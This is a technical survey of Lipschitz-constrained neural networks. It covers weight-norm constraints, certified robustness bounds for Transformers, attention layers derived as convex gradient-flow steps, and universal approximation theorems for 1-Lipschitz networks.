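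Kim and colleagues kept the ordinary residual sum x + f(x) but divided L2 attention by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant to bring that constant below 1. This makes the sum invertible, which some generative models require. To recover x from an output y, one repeatedly replaces the current guess x̂ with y − f(x̂), and the guesses converge because f shrinks distances. The forward step can still nearly double distances, so the Lipschitz bound for a stack of these layers can still grow exponentially with depth.

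### Keeping the weight matrices small

All the bounds above depend on the weight matrices, which ordinary training can make arbitrarily large. Qi and colleagues divide each feed-forward and convolution matrix by its spectral norm before training but let the norm grow afterwards. Large and colleagues also start with suitable norms but do not enforce them later. Newhouse and colleagues constrain the matrices after every training step and compare seven ways of doing so.

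The RMS operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply the RMS size of a vector. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, it equals the spectral norm times √(d_in/d_out). In a feed-forward layer that widens vectors from 512 to 2,048 coordinates and then narrows them back to 512, limiting this norm to 1 limits the spectral norm to 2 for the first matrix and 1/2 for the second.

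Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value. Singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 0.25 and 0.125, so this also shrinks directions that were already within the limit of 1. Power iteration underestimates the largest singular value, so the normalised matrix's norm can slightly exceed the limit. In Newhouse and colleagues' large models the excess was around 10 percent, so a certificate has to use the norms of the final matrices rather than the intended ones.

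Orthogonal projection pushes every singular value to 1. One method repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Brau and colleagues note that only a few such steps are practical after each weight update, so the matrix ends up only close to orthogonal. To make W exactly orthogonal, one can compute it as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every square matrix θ, or use an optimiser that moves only within the set of orthogonal matrices.

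A square orthogonal matrix preserves all distances, so for a chain of such matrices, the product of the norms equals the chain's true Lipschitz constant. But the chain cannot suppress any direction, even one that carries only noise.

The two methods that Newhouse and colleagues introduced try to change only the singular values that exceed a limit σ_max. The spectral hammer sets the largest singular value to σ_max and leaves the others unchanged. This does not guarantee that every singular value ends up within the limit, because several can exceed it at once. For example, if two singular values are 5 and 4.9 and the limit is 4, one application leaves them at 4 and 4.9.

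The spectral soft cap acts on all singular values at once. It applies the polynomial x − αx³ to the matrix W and then x + αx³ to the result, where the cube of W means WWᵀW. These odd polynomials change the singular values but not the singular vectors. To leading order, the two steps reduce a singular value σ by 3α²σ⁵, so large values shrink much more than small ones.

### Why Muon makes a hard cap possible

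Setting the soft cap requires knowing in advance how much a training step can increase the matrix's spectral norm. AdamW, a standard optimiser, does not control the spectral norm of its updates. Muon, a newer one, makes each update nearly orthogonal before scaling it by the learning rate η, so the update's spectral norm is at most η. By the triangle inequality, a step can raise the matrix's spectral norm from σ_max to at most σ_max + η, so the soft cap only has to undo an increase of at most η.

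For example, let σ_max = 1 and η = 0.01. The cap must map 1.01 back to 1, which requires an α of about 0.058. This reduces a singular value of 0.5 by only about 0.0003. Newhouse and colleagues proved that a smallest suitable α always exists and found it by solving a quartic equation. They recalculate it when the learning rate changes. Their version of Muon can exceed the intended norm by up to 14.5 percent, so they allow for this excess plus a 5 percent safety margin.

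They also tested a spectral hard cap, which approximates replacing σ with the smaller of σ and σ_max. The approximation error does not shrink with the learning rate, so it can build up late in training.

With Muon, even ordinary weight decay strictly bounds the norm of a weight matrix. At each step, weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη, which reduces a norm of w by ληw, while the update adds at most η. The reduction equals the largest possible increase at w = 1/λ, so a decay parameter of 0.1 keeps the norm at or below 10 if it starts in that range. Methods that measure the matrix after the update, such as exact spectral normalisation, guarantee their bound without Muon. But in Newhouse and colleagues' experiments, Muon also improved the trade-off between accuracy and the Lipschitz bound for spectral normalisation.

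### A certified bound for the whole network

Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and combined weighted residual averages, constrained weight matrices and attention divided by d. They calculated a Lipschitz bound in two steps because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on the size of its inputs.

The first step bounds the size of the tokens at every layer:

- Each token starts with an RMS size of at most 1.
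- A feed-forward layer can multiply this by the norms of its two matrices, divided by 1.1289. The division is valid because the network uses GELU/1.1289, and GELU never increases the absolute value of a number.
- An attention layer can multiply it by the norms of its value and output matrices, since the attention weights add up to 1.
- The residual connection averages the old bound with the bound on the block's output.

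The second step uses these sizes to bound the Lipschitz constant. If the network up to some point has a constant of at most L, the next residual connection raises the bound to

L × ((N − 1)/N + c/N),

where c is the block's constant. For a feed-forward layer, c is at most the product of the two matrix norms. Newhouse and colleagues also divide this product by 1.1289, which is a mistake, since GELU/1.1289 has a constant of exactly 1. Correcting it raises the bound by about 6 percent for a network with 24 residual connections and matrix norms of 1, and by a factor of at most 4.3 for larger norms.

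For an attention layer, the composition rule gives

c ≤ ⅓ ‖W_out‖ (‖Q‖ + ‖K‖ + ‖V‖) × max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where W_out is the output matrix. The last factor uses the token sizes from the first step, and this makes the bound extremely sensitive to the weights. The table applies the two steps to a network of 12 attention and 12 feed-forward layers in which all matrices have the same norm. It leaves out the small GELU correction in the first step and any scaling of the final output.

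| Norm of every matrix | Bound on token size at the end | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | 17 | about 2 × 10¹³ |

With matrix norms of 2, the 12 feed-forward layers together contribute a factor of about 4, and attention contributes the rest. Token sizes can grow at every layer, and the attention bound grows with their square. The same mechanism explains the bound of 10²⁶⁴ for the 145-million-parameter model, whose matrix norms are limited to 16. Its feed-forward layers contribute a factor of roughly 10¹³, and attention contributes nearly all the rest.

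The trained model's largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, far below these worst-case sizes. Furuya and colleagues instead use their bounds on the tokens to limit the step size of each gradient-step attention layer so that the layer stays 1-Lipschitz in the query.

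## Attention and feed-forward layers as gradient-flow steps

A residual connection can double distances because the layer may push two vectors apart along the direction in which they already differ. If the layer always pushes them towards each other by a small enough amount, adding its output cannot increase their distance. Furuya and colleagues ensure this in every layer of their Transformer by subtracting from the layer's input a multiple of the gradient of a convex function, called the potential. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, had earlier derived such layers for networks without attention.

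### Points that slide down a convex potential

A residual layer x + F(x) moves a vector a short way in the direction F(x). A stack of many such layers resembles a continuous motion with velocity F(x), and Meunier and colleagues study this motion first. If F is minus the gradient of a potential f, the motion is a gradient flow,

dx/dt = −∇f(x),

in which every point moves downhill in the steepest direction, at a speed equal to the slope. Let x and z be two points that move in this way. Half their squared distance changes at the rate

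−⟨∇f(x) − ∇f(z), x − z⟩.

When f is convex, this inner product is never negative, so the distance between the two points never grows. In one variable, this is because the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right. If both points move left, the right-hand one moves at least as fast, so the gap cannot widen. If both move right, the left-hand one moves at least as fast, and again the gap cannot widen. Two points on opposite sides of the minimum move toward each other.

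Gradient flow on a convex potential never moves two points farther apart. On x²/2, the gap between them shrinks to 37 percent of its size in one unit of time, and on a flat stretch the gap stays the same because nothing moves. On a potential that is not convex, the flow can move points apart, as when two balls released on either side of a ridge roll away from each other. On −x²/2, the gap grows by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time.

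Meunier and colleagues also allow a rotation term Ax in the velocity, where the matrix A satisfies Aᵀ = −A. This term is always perpendicular to x, so it rotates the difference between two points without changing its length.

### One explicit step

A network cannot follow the flow exactly. The simplest approximation, the explicit Euler method, computes the gradient once, at the starting point, and moves in a straight line:

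x → x − h∇f(x),

where h is the step size. A gradient-step layer is one such step. If h is too large, the step overshoots. On the potential x²/2 the gradient is x, so the step multiplies every point by 1 − h. With h = 1, all points land on the minimum at zero. With h = 2, each point lands on its mirror image, and distances stay the same. With h = 2.5, the step multiplies every point by −1.5, and distances grow by half.

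The largest safe step depends on how quickly the gradient can change. A function is L-smooth if its gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The Hessian H(x), the symmetric matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes near x. Convexity means its eigenvalues are never negative, and L-smoothness means they never exceed L.

The Jacobian of the step is I − hH(x). It has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian, and each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian becomes 1 − hλ. All eigenvalues of the Jacobian therefore lie between 1 − hL and 1. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so it is at most 1 whenever 1 − hL is at least −1, which means

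h ≤ 2/L.

If L is the smallest possible smoothness constant, any larger step h moves some points apart. At some point, the Hessian has an eigenvalue λ with hλ > 2, so the step increases the distance between nearby points that differ in the direction of its eigenvector.

At the largest safe step size, the subtracted term h∇f(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the sum rule for Lipschitz constants only bounds the step's constant by 1 + 2 = 3, while its true value is at most 1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, point out that the sum rule is hard to improve on for a residual layer with a general F. The proof here gets a tighter bound by using the fact that the Jacobian of F is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues.

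Rotations need different treatment because an explicit step lengthens the vector v at every step size h. Since Av is perpendicular to v, the squared length of v + hAv is ‖v‖² + h²‖Av‖². Meunier and colleagues therefore propose the midpoint method for rotations, which multiplies v by an orthogonal matrix. Furuya and colleagues omit rotations and use only gradient steps.

### The feed-forward layer

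The feed-forward version of the layer is

x → x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

with a matrix W, a bias vector b and a step size τ. Its potential has one term for each row wᵢ of W:

g(x) = Σ ½ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)².

Each term is zero on one side of a plane and rises quadratically on the other. A gradient step pushes points on the rising side back towards the plane and does not move points on the flat side.

Where the Hessian exists, it is the sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ over the rows whose ReLU is active. For a unit vector v, this gives a curvature of Σ(wᵢ·v)² over the active rows, which is at most ‖Wv‖² and therefore at most ‖W‖². The potential is then ‖W‖²-smooth, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz if

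τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

The potential has no Hessian where a ReLU switches on or off, but this does not affect the result because the layer is continuous and linear between those points. Meunier and colleagues proved this bound, and Furuya and colleagues take it from *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023). It holds for any activation function that never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. GELU does not qualify because it decreases for inputs below about −0.75, which makes the potential nonconvex.

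The smallest example has one input, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the largest step allowed. The layer computes x + 2ReLU(−x). It leaves a positive x unchanged and maps a negative x to x − 2x = −x, so the output is |x|. Halving the step to τ = 1 gives max(0, x), which is ReLU. With τ = 3, the slope on the negative side is −2, and the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

The explicit step can produce |x| because it overshoots, carrying negative points past zero. Paths of the continuous flow cannot cross, so it moves negative points towards zero but never past it, and therefore cannot produce |x|. In two dimensions, the same overshoot can sort a pair of numbers. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and τ = 2, the step maps (s, t) to (max(s, t), min(s, t)). Murari and colleagues use this layer as a main ingredient of their approximation proof.

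The bound on τ can be too strict. If W has the two rows 1 and −1, the layer computes x − τ(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which equals (1 − τ)x, so it is 1-Lipschitz for every τ from 0 to 2. But the bound allows τ only up to 1, because ‖W‖² = 2 counts both rows even though only one can be active at a time.

An ordinary feed-forward layer has two independent matrices. In a gradient-flow layer, the first is W and the second is fixed as −τWᵀ, which halves the number of weights. At the size of the original Transformer, each layer would have about 1.05 million weights instead of 2.1 million. The Jacobian is always symmetric, so one layer cannot rotate its input. Murari and colleagues showed that a single layer can represent any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Two layers can rotate a bounded set of points, because each layer can reflect the set in a plane, and successive reflections in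 two different planes make a rotation. A layer reflects the set if W is a single row with norm 1, the bias is large enough to keep that row active on the whole set, and the step τ is 2.

Because power iteration underestimates ‖W‖, the computed step can be too long. If the estimate is 10 percent too low, τ‖W‖² can reach 2.47 instead of 2, and the layer's Lipschitz constant can be 1.47. Over 12 such layers, the bound grows to about 100.

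### The attention layer

Furuya and colleagues found a convex potential whose gradient is softmax attention. Write the score of a context token y for the query x as x·Ay, where A = QᵀK combines the query and key matrices. (This A is the transpose of the matrix used for the bounds on ordinary attention, and the factor 1/√dₖ is now part of it.) The potential is the logarithm of the average exponential score:

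λ(x) = log((exp(x·Ay₁) + … + exp(x·Ayₙ)) / n).

Differentiating the logarithm divides each exponential by their sum, which produces the softmax weights pⱼ. The gradient is

∇λ(x) = p₁Ay₁ + … + pₙAyₙ.

This is the output of an attention head whose value matrix is A. One explicit step of size η gives the new layer:

x → x − η(p₁Ay₁ + … + pₙAyₙ).

The Hessian of λ is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. A variance appears for the same reason in the proof that ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant. A covariance matrix never has negative eigenvalues, so λ is convex.

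Let S be the greatest length of Ay for any token y in the region where the context tokens can lie. The variance in any direction is at most the average squared length of the vectors Ayⱼ, and hence at most S². By the same argument as for the feed-forward layer, the attention layer is 1-Lipschitz in the query if

η ≤ 2/S².

This condition does not depend on the number of tokens. It also does not depend on the query's position, so for a fixed context the bound holds for any query, even one outside the region.

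With single-number tokens, A is a number a. For a context that consists of 1 and −1, the potential is log cosh(ax), its gradient is a·tanh(ax), and the layer computes

x − ηa tanh(ax).

The slope is 1 − ηa² at x = 0 and approaches 1 far from zero, where nearly all the attention falls on one token and the variance approaches zero. Since S = |a|, the rule allows η up to 2/a², at which the slope at zero is −1. With a = 1 and η = 1, queries at 0.5 and −0.5 move to about 0.04 and −0.04. With η = 3, which exceeds this limit, queries at 0.1 and −0.1 move to about −0.2 and 0.2, doubling the distance between them.

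Under this rule, the more sharply a layer can attend, the less it can move a query. The subtracted vector has length at most ηS, which is at most 2/S. With a = 10, for instance, the scores separate the tokens 1 and −1 much more sharply, but the layer can move the query by at most 0.2. If the tokens fill a ball of radius R, then S = ‖A‖R, and the layer can move a query by at most a fraction 2/(‖A‖R²) of the radius. In BERT and GPT-2, ‖A‖R² is at least in the hundreds. At a value of 200, a gradient-step layer could move a query by at most 1 percent of R, so a network that needs such sharp attention would need many layers to change a token substantially.

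The estimate S² makes this restriction stricter than the layer requires, because shifting all the points together changes S but not the variance. If every Ay lies between 9 and 11, then S² = 121 and the rule limits η to about 0.017. The variance is at most 1, so a step of 2 would be safe. One could therefore replace S with the radius of the smallest ball, centred anywhere, that contains all the vectors Ay.

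A second estimate uses the softmax constant of 1/2 from *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025). This constant implies that the Hessian of λ has norm at most half the squared spectral norm of the matrix with rows Ay₁, …, Ayₙ. For two perpendicular rows of length s, the bound is s²/2 instead of the first estimate's s², so the permitted step doubles. The second estimate is usually worse for long contexts, because the matrix's norm tends to grow with the number of rows.

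Furuya and colleagues define the layer with one head. Several heads would also work, since a sum of convex potentials is convex. Their Hessians add up, so the step size would have to be at most 2 divided by the sum of the heads' S² values.

### What the minus sign and the tied matrix remove

If ordinary attention used the same tied value matrix, it would compute x + η(p₁Ay₁ + … + pₙAyₙ), which is a gradient ascent step on the potential. Its Jacobian is the identity plus η times the covariance, so it never brings nearby queries closer together, and it moves them apart wherever the attended tokens differ in the relevant direction. In the example with context 1 and −1, queries at 0.5 and −0.5 move to about 0.96 and −0.96 when a = η = 1. The gap grows from 1 to 1.92, whereas the gradient descent step reduces it to 0.08.

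The gradient-step layer is an ordinary attention head with a residual connection and its value matrix V restricted to −ηA. Without this restriction, the layer's Jacobian with respect to the query is I + VCAᵀ, where C is the covariance of the context tokens under the attention weights. This matrix can stretch some directions by any amount. Setting V = −ηA makes the second term −ηACAᵀ, which has no positive eigenvalues in any context.

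The minus sign makes a query move in a direction that lowers the scores on which its attention is concentrated, so it cannot move towards the tokens it matches best, as it can in ordinary attention. Reversing the sign of A does not change this. In the example, a and −a give the same layer because a·tanh(ax) is the same for both. As a result, the layer cannot move two nearly equal queries near different tokens. No 1-Lipschitz layer can, because the distance between the queries would have to grow.

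Tying the value matrix to A rules out some layers that already satisfy the Lipschitz bound. If A = 0 and the value matrix V is free, ordinary attention adds V times the unweighted average of the context to every query. This shifts all queries equally, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the query. The tied layer with A = 0 leaves every query unchanged. In general, a tied head reads from the context tokens only the information it also uses to score them.

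Extra coordinates recover much of this ability. If each token consists of a key, a value and an empty slot filled with zeros, A can be chosen so that Ay holds a multiple of y's key in the key position and a multiple of y's value in the slot position. Since the query's slot is zero, the score x·Ay depends only on the keys, and the step writes minus a multiple of the attended values into the slot. The layer can therefore match tokens by one feature and retrieve another. The step also changes the query's key, and the filled slot affects the scores in later layers, so the next lookup needs a new slot. In their approximation proof, Furuya and colleagues write an average over the context into an extra coordinate of this kind.

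The difference between the two signs is easy to miss because other papers also describe ordinary attention as gradient descent. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) describes a softmax attention layer with its residual connection as a gradient descent step on a Helmholtz free energy, which is minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Apart from a quadratic term, descending this energy means ascending a function like λ. Both layers descend some function, but in general only the potential of Furuya and colleagues is convex.

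Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, study a related energy, the negative of the sum of exp(score) over all pairs of tokens. They prove that continuous-time attention with one head lowers this energy if the value matrix equals the average of the query-key product and its transpose. The value matrix has to be symmetric because all tokens move at once, so each token enters the energy both as a query and as a key. Furuya and colleagues hold the context fixed while varying the query, so their A can be asymmetric.

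Tomihari and Karakida doubt that an energy describes the best-performing models well. AKOrN, a network of coupled oscillators that applies the same layer repeatedly, performs better without the conditions that would guarantee an energy. If a network repeats a stack of gradient-step layers with a fixed context and step sizes strictly below their limits, the query cannot keep oscillating and must either converge or drift away without bound. However, Tomihari and Karakida also found that neighbouring states in high-performing looped models neither separate nor merge quickly on average, which is compatible with a Lipschitz constant of 1 but not with one far below 1.

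### The step size depends on where the tokens are

The limit on τ depends only on the weights, but the limit on η also depends on the tokens, through S. Because S grows without bound as the tokens move outwards, no positive η is safe for all contexts unless A = 0. Furuya and colleagues therefore assume that the tokens start in a closed and bounded region, and they assign each later layer an input region that contains everything the layer before it can produce. Each attention layer has its own limit on η.

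Under these conditions, the whole stack is 1-Lipschitz in the query. The context tokens update one another from layer to layer, but the query does not influence them. For a fixed context, each attention layer therefore applies a fixed potential to the query, so the query passes through a chain of 1-Lipschitz maps. If the query token also belongs to the context, changing it also changes the potentials, and the 1-Lipschitz bound does not cover this second effect.

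Balls centered at the origin give a rough version of the regions that is easy to compute. Suppose the tokens lie within a distance R of the origin and ‖A‖ = 1. Then S = R, the largest permitted step size η is 2/R², and the attention layer moves a token by at most 2/R, so the next ball has radius R + 2/R. A 1-Lipschitz feed-forward layer without a bias maps zero to zero, so it does not enlarge the ball. Starting from R = 1, the radius grows to 3 after one attention layer, 3.7 after two and 7.4 after twelve. The largest permitted η falls from 2 in the first attention layer to 0.04 in the twelfth.

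This growth is roughly proportional to the square root of the depth, much slower than that of the certified bounds for constrained ordinary Transformers. The first jump is nearly attainable, since a query at 1 whose context lies almost entirely at −1 moves to almost 3. But later balls probably include many positions that no token ever reaches, which would make the steps smaller than necessary.

More precise regions make S harder to compute. For a ball, computing S requires only the spectral norm of A. For a box, in which each coordinate has its own limits, it requires maximising the convex quadratic ‖Ay‖² over the box, the same NP-hard problem that makes exact Lipschitz constants hard to compute. In their ICML 2026 slides, Furuya and colleagues list this difficulty first under future work, since the regions are generally hard to estimate precisely.

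If S were instead calculated from the tokens actually present in the context, the layer would still be 1-Lipschitz in the query for each fixed context, but the separate bound on how the output responds to changes in the context would no longer hold. That bound measures a change by what share of the context moves and how far. A single distant token in a very long context is a negligible share, yet it would reduce the step for every query.

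### Implicit steps

An implicit Euler step avoids the limit on the step size. It uses the gradient at the end of the step instead of the beginning, so the new point u has to satisfy

u = x − h∇f(u).

Equivalently, u minimises f(u) + ‖u − x‖²/(2h), which balances a low potential against staying close to x. The function that takes x to u is the proximal map of f. It is 1-Lipschitz for every convex f and every positive h. To see this, let u and v be the new points for the inputs x and z, and subtract the two equations:

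(u − v) + h(∇f(u) − ∇f(v)) = x − z.

Taking the inner product of both sides with u − v makes the left-hand side ‖u − v‖² plus a term that is non-negative by convexity. The right-hand side is at most ‖x − z‖‖u − v‖, so ‖u − v‖ is at most ‖x − z‖. *Neural Operators Which Certifiably Simultaneously Solve Infinitely Many Convex Programs* (2025) proves that the minimiser always exists and is unique. It also gives the smaller constant 1/(1 + hμ) for potentials that curve upwards by at least μ in every direction.

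The table compares the factors by which the three kinds of motion multiply a difference in a direction of constant curvature λ.

| Step size × curvature | Exact flow | Explicit step | Implicit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.25 |

The implicit step never overshoots, which also limits what it can compute. In one dimension, a proximal map never decreases, so no single implicit step can produce |x|. Explicit steps of at most 1/L have the same limitation because, by a theorem of Moreau, each is the proximal map of some other convex function. Only explicit steps between 1/L and 2/L can give an output that decreases as the input increases.

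The guarantee for an implicit attention step does not depend on S, so there is no need to track regions through the network. With the context 1 and −1, a = 1 and η = 3, the explicit layer is not 1-Lipschitz. The implicit layer solves u + 3 tanh(u) = x, which takes a query at 1 to about 0.25, and its slope is always between 1/4 and 1. *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission cited by Furuya and colleagues, derives self-attention from convex gradient flows and uses proximal maps. As the title indicates, its bound is global and does not depend on the number of tokens. L2 attention also has a global bound, but it grows with sequence length.

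The disadvantage of the implicit layer is that it takes more computation. The explicit layer needs one pass over the context, like ordinary attention. The implicit layer has no closed formula because its softmax weights depend on the unknown point u, so a solver has to find u by repeated passes.

Pethick's analysis of recurrent-depth models, which apply the same block many times, shows how such a solver could work. These models usually feed the original input back in at every round. Pethick proved that this is a form of Halpern iteration, a classical method for finding fixed points:

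z → βx + (1 − β)T(z),

where T is the block and β is the weight of the input. If T is an explicit gradient step of size h, the iteration converges to an implicit step of size h(1 − β)/β. With β = 1/2, the implicit step has the same size as the explicit one, and the error at least halves in every round as long as T is 1-Lipschitz. Ten rounds then reduce the error a thousandfold. For an implicit step ten times as large, β has to be 1/11, and the same accuracy can take about 73 rounds.

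The step size h inside the loop still depends on S, but a poor choice now affects only the loop's convergence. The result can also be checked by computing the residual r = u + h∇f(u) − x at the point u where the solver stops. Since u is the exact output for the input x + r, its error is at most ‖r‖. For two inputs, the distance between the computed outputs therefore exceeds the distance between the inputs by at most the sum of the two residual norms.

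Pethick makes attention blocks Lipschitz through doubly stochastic attention, normalised inputs and limits on the weight matrices, rather than through gradient steps. In doubly stochastic attention, the weights each token receives from all queries add up to 1, as do the weights each query assigns. Meunier and colleagues tried implicit steps in their attention-free networks, but preliminary results were not competitive and training took prohibitively long, so they continued with explicit steps.

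## Universal approximation with a fixed Lipschitz constant

An ordinary universal approximation theorem covers every continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot match functions steeper than that constant allows. For example, x² rises by 3/4 between 1/2 and 1, but a 1-Lipschitz function rises by at most 1/2, so a 1-Lipschitz network must have an error of at least 1/8 at one of the two points. The function |x| − 1/8 stays within 1/8 of x² everywhere between −1 and 1, so 1/8 is the best possible error on that interval, however large the network.

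1-Lipschitz networks can only be expected to approximate 1-Lipschitz functions. A family of these networks is dense, or universal, if, for every 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set and every error tolerance, it contains a network that approximates the function within that tolerance.

Results for the constant 1 carry over to any other constant L. To approximate an L-Lipschitz function f to within ε, one approximates f/L to within ε/L and multiplies the network's output by L. One can also rescale the inputs from a cube of side M to a cube of side 1, since f(Mx)/M is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is. Each rescaling divides the allowed error by the same factor as the function. For example, approximating a 10-Lipschitz function on a cube of side 5 to within 0.1 amounts to approximating a 1-Lipschitz function on the unit cube to within 0.002.

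### Where the bound comes from

Density theorems for Lipschitz networks make three different promises about the bound:

- By selection: the family consists of all networks of some design that happen to be 1-Lipschitz. The weights alone do not show which networks belong to it.
- By construction: every layer obeys a limit that one can check from its weights, and together these limits make the network 1-Lipschitz.
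- Closeness only: some network comes close to each 1-Lipschitz target, but the network itself may be steeper than the target.

Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, proved that networks with a single hidden layer and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any function with the same bound. The proof first multiplies the target by 1 − ε/2, which changes its values only slightly but leaves some room below the maximum slope of 1. It then smooths the result, which uses half of this room. Older theorems provide a network that approximates both the smoothed function and its derivatives, and if the derivatives are accurate enough, the network's slope stays below 1. Eckstein also showed that for a given ε, one width is enough for all targets.

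In *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022) give a similar result for deep ReLU networks but consider it of limited practical relevance, because computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. It is therefore difficult to check whether a trained network belongs to the dense family.

Layer norms are a poor substitute for knowing a network's true Lipschitz constant. *ExLipBaB* (2026) describes unconstrained ReLU networks trained on |x| from 20 random starting points. Most had a true constant very close to 1, but the bound computed from the layers was, on average, almost three times the true value.

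Limiting only one part of a network may not restrict what it can approximate. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that place the flow of du/dt = σ(Au + b) between two matrices. If only the Lipschitz constant of the flow or only the norms of the outer matrices are limited, the network can still approximate every continuous function, including x², because the unlimited part compensates for the limited one. With both limits, the network loses this ability, and the paper derives upper and lower bounds on the remaining error.

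### Why ReLU layers lose slope

The natural way to build a Lipschitz bound into a network is to give every weight matrix a norm of at most 1 and use ReLU in between. This makes even |x| difficult to represent. The usual formula, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses one matrix to map x to (x, −x) and another to add the two ReLU outputs. Each matrix has spectral norm √2, and dividing both by √2 satisfies the constraint but produces |x|/2.

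Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, traced the problem to the network's gradient, which is a product of the weight matrices with some coordinates deleted wherever a ReLU is off. Since no matrix can enlarge the gradient, it can have length 1 only if no ReLU deletes part of it. They proved that a network of this kind is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Neumayer and colleagues proved the stronger result that at most one of the network's linear pieces can have a gradient of length 1. The function |x| has two such pieces, so no network of this kind can represent it exactly.

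Whether such a network can come close to |x| depends on the norm. Suppose the constraint is on the maximum norm, which for a matrix means that the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1. Neumayer and colleagues showed that ReLU networks are then not universal, using a measure that in one dimension is the total change in slope. A simple version of the argument counts the slope as zero outside the interval and adds up all its changes:

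- A line of slope 1 has a total of 2, because the slope rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0.
- Weighted sums with total weight at most 1 cannot raise the largest total, and neither can ReLU.
- The function |x| has a total of 4, because its slope goes from 0 to −1, then to 1, then back to 0.

Such a network can do no better than |x|/2 at any depth. A zigzag with nine turns can have a slope of at most 0.1.

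The argument fails for the spectral norm because a row of 100 weights equal to 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 1 but a sum of 10. For years nobody knew whether ReLU networks with a spectral norm constraint were universal, and both theory and experiments suggested that they were not. Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proved that they are. These networks cannot equal |x|, but they can come arbitrarily close if they are deep enough.

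### Sorting activations

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the coordinates into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and maps a pair (s, t) to (max(s, t), min(s, t)). Sorting only rearranges numbers, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the gradient's norm. A network can then compute the absolute value with only two matrices of norm 1. The first maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second matrix, (1, −1)/√2, maps this to |x|.

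Their experiments used the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that mass must travel to turn one probability distribution into another. It equals the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages over the two distributions. They chose pairs of distributions at a distance of exactly 1, for which the best function is a cone with slope 1 everywhere, and trained networks with limited spectral norms to find it. In 128 dimensions, three-layer networks reached 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with MaxMin and 1.00 with an activation that sorts the whole layer. Seven layers raised the ReLU result only to 0.60.

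The loss also appears in tasks that do not require full slope everywhere. When Anil and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with a certified bound of 10, the ReLU network's largest observed slope was closer to 8, while the sorting network came much nearer the bound. With tighter bounds, more of the ReLU network's units also stayed active. In the worst case, about 10 percent were active for every input and so acted linearly.

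Neumayer and colleagues used activations that act on one number at a time and learned their shape as a continuous piecewise-linear function. They proved that three linear pieces are enough, because no other 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on one number at a time lets a network approximate more functions. When the spectral norms of the weights are bounded, these networks are at least as expressive as sorting networks.

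### The Restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem

The maximum and minimum of two 1-Lipschitz functions are always 1-Lipschitz, but their sum can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Ordinary universality proofs, which add up many simple functions, therefore do not work here. Anil and colleagues proved a density theorem for lattices, which are sets of functions that contain the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of their members.

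The theorem concerns a lattice A of 1-Lipschitz real-valued functions on a compact set X with at least two points. Suppose that for any two different points x and y in X, and any real numbers a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in A takes the value a at x and b at y. Then A is dense in the 1-Lipschitz real-valued functions on X.

The classical Stone–Weierstrass theorem for lattices requires that, for any two distinct points and any two values, some function in the lattice takes those values at those points. The restricted version requires this only for values that a 1-Lipschitz function can take at those points.

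To prove the theorem, let g be the 1-Lipschitz target and ε the allowed error.

1. Match the target at two points. For every pair x and y, choose a function f in A that equals g at both. One exists because |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖.
2. Take minima. Fix x and let y vary. Each f equals g at its own y, and the difference f − g can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so f stays below g + ε at all points closer than ε/2 to y. Since X is compact, finitely many balls of this radius cover it. The minimum of the corresponding functions lies below g + ε everywhere and still equals g at x.
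3. Take maxima. There is now one such minimum for every x. By the same reasoning, it stays above g − ε at all points closer than ε/2 to x. Finitely many of these balls again cover X, and the maximum of the corresponding minima lies above g − ε everywhere. It also lies below g + ε, because each of the minima does.

The result belongs to A, because A is a lattice, and it is within ε of g.

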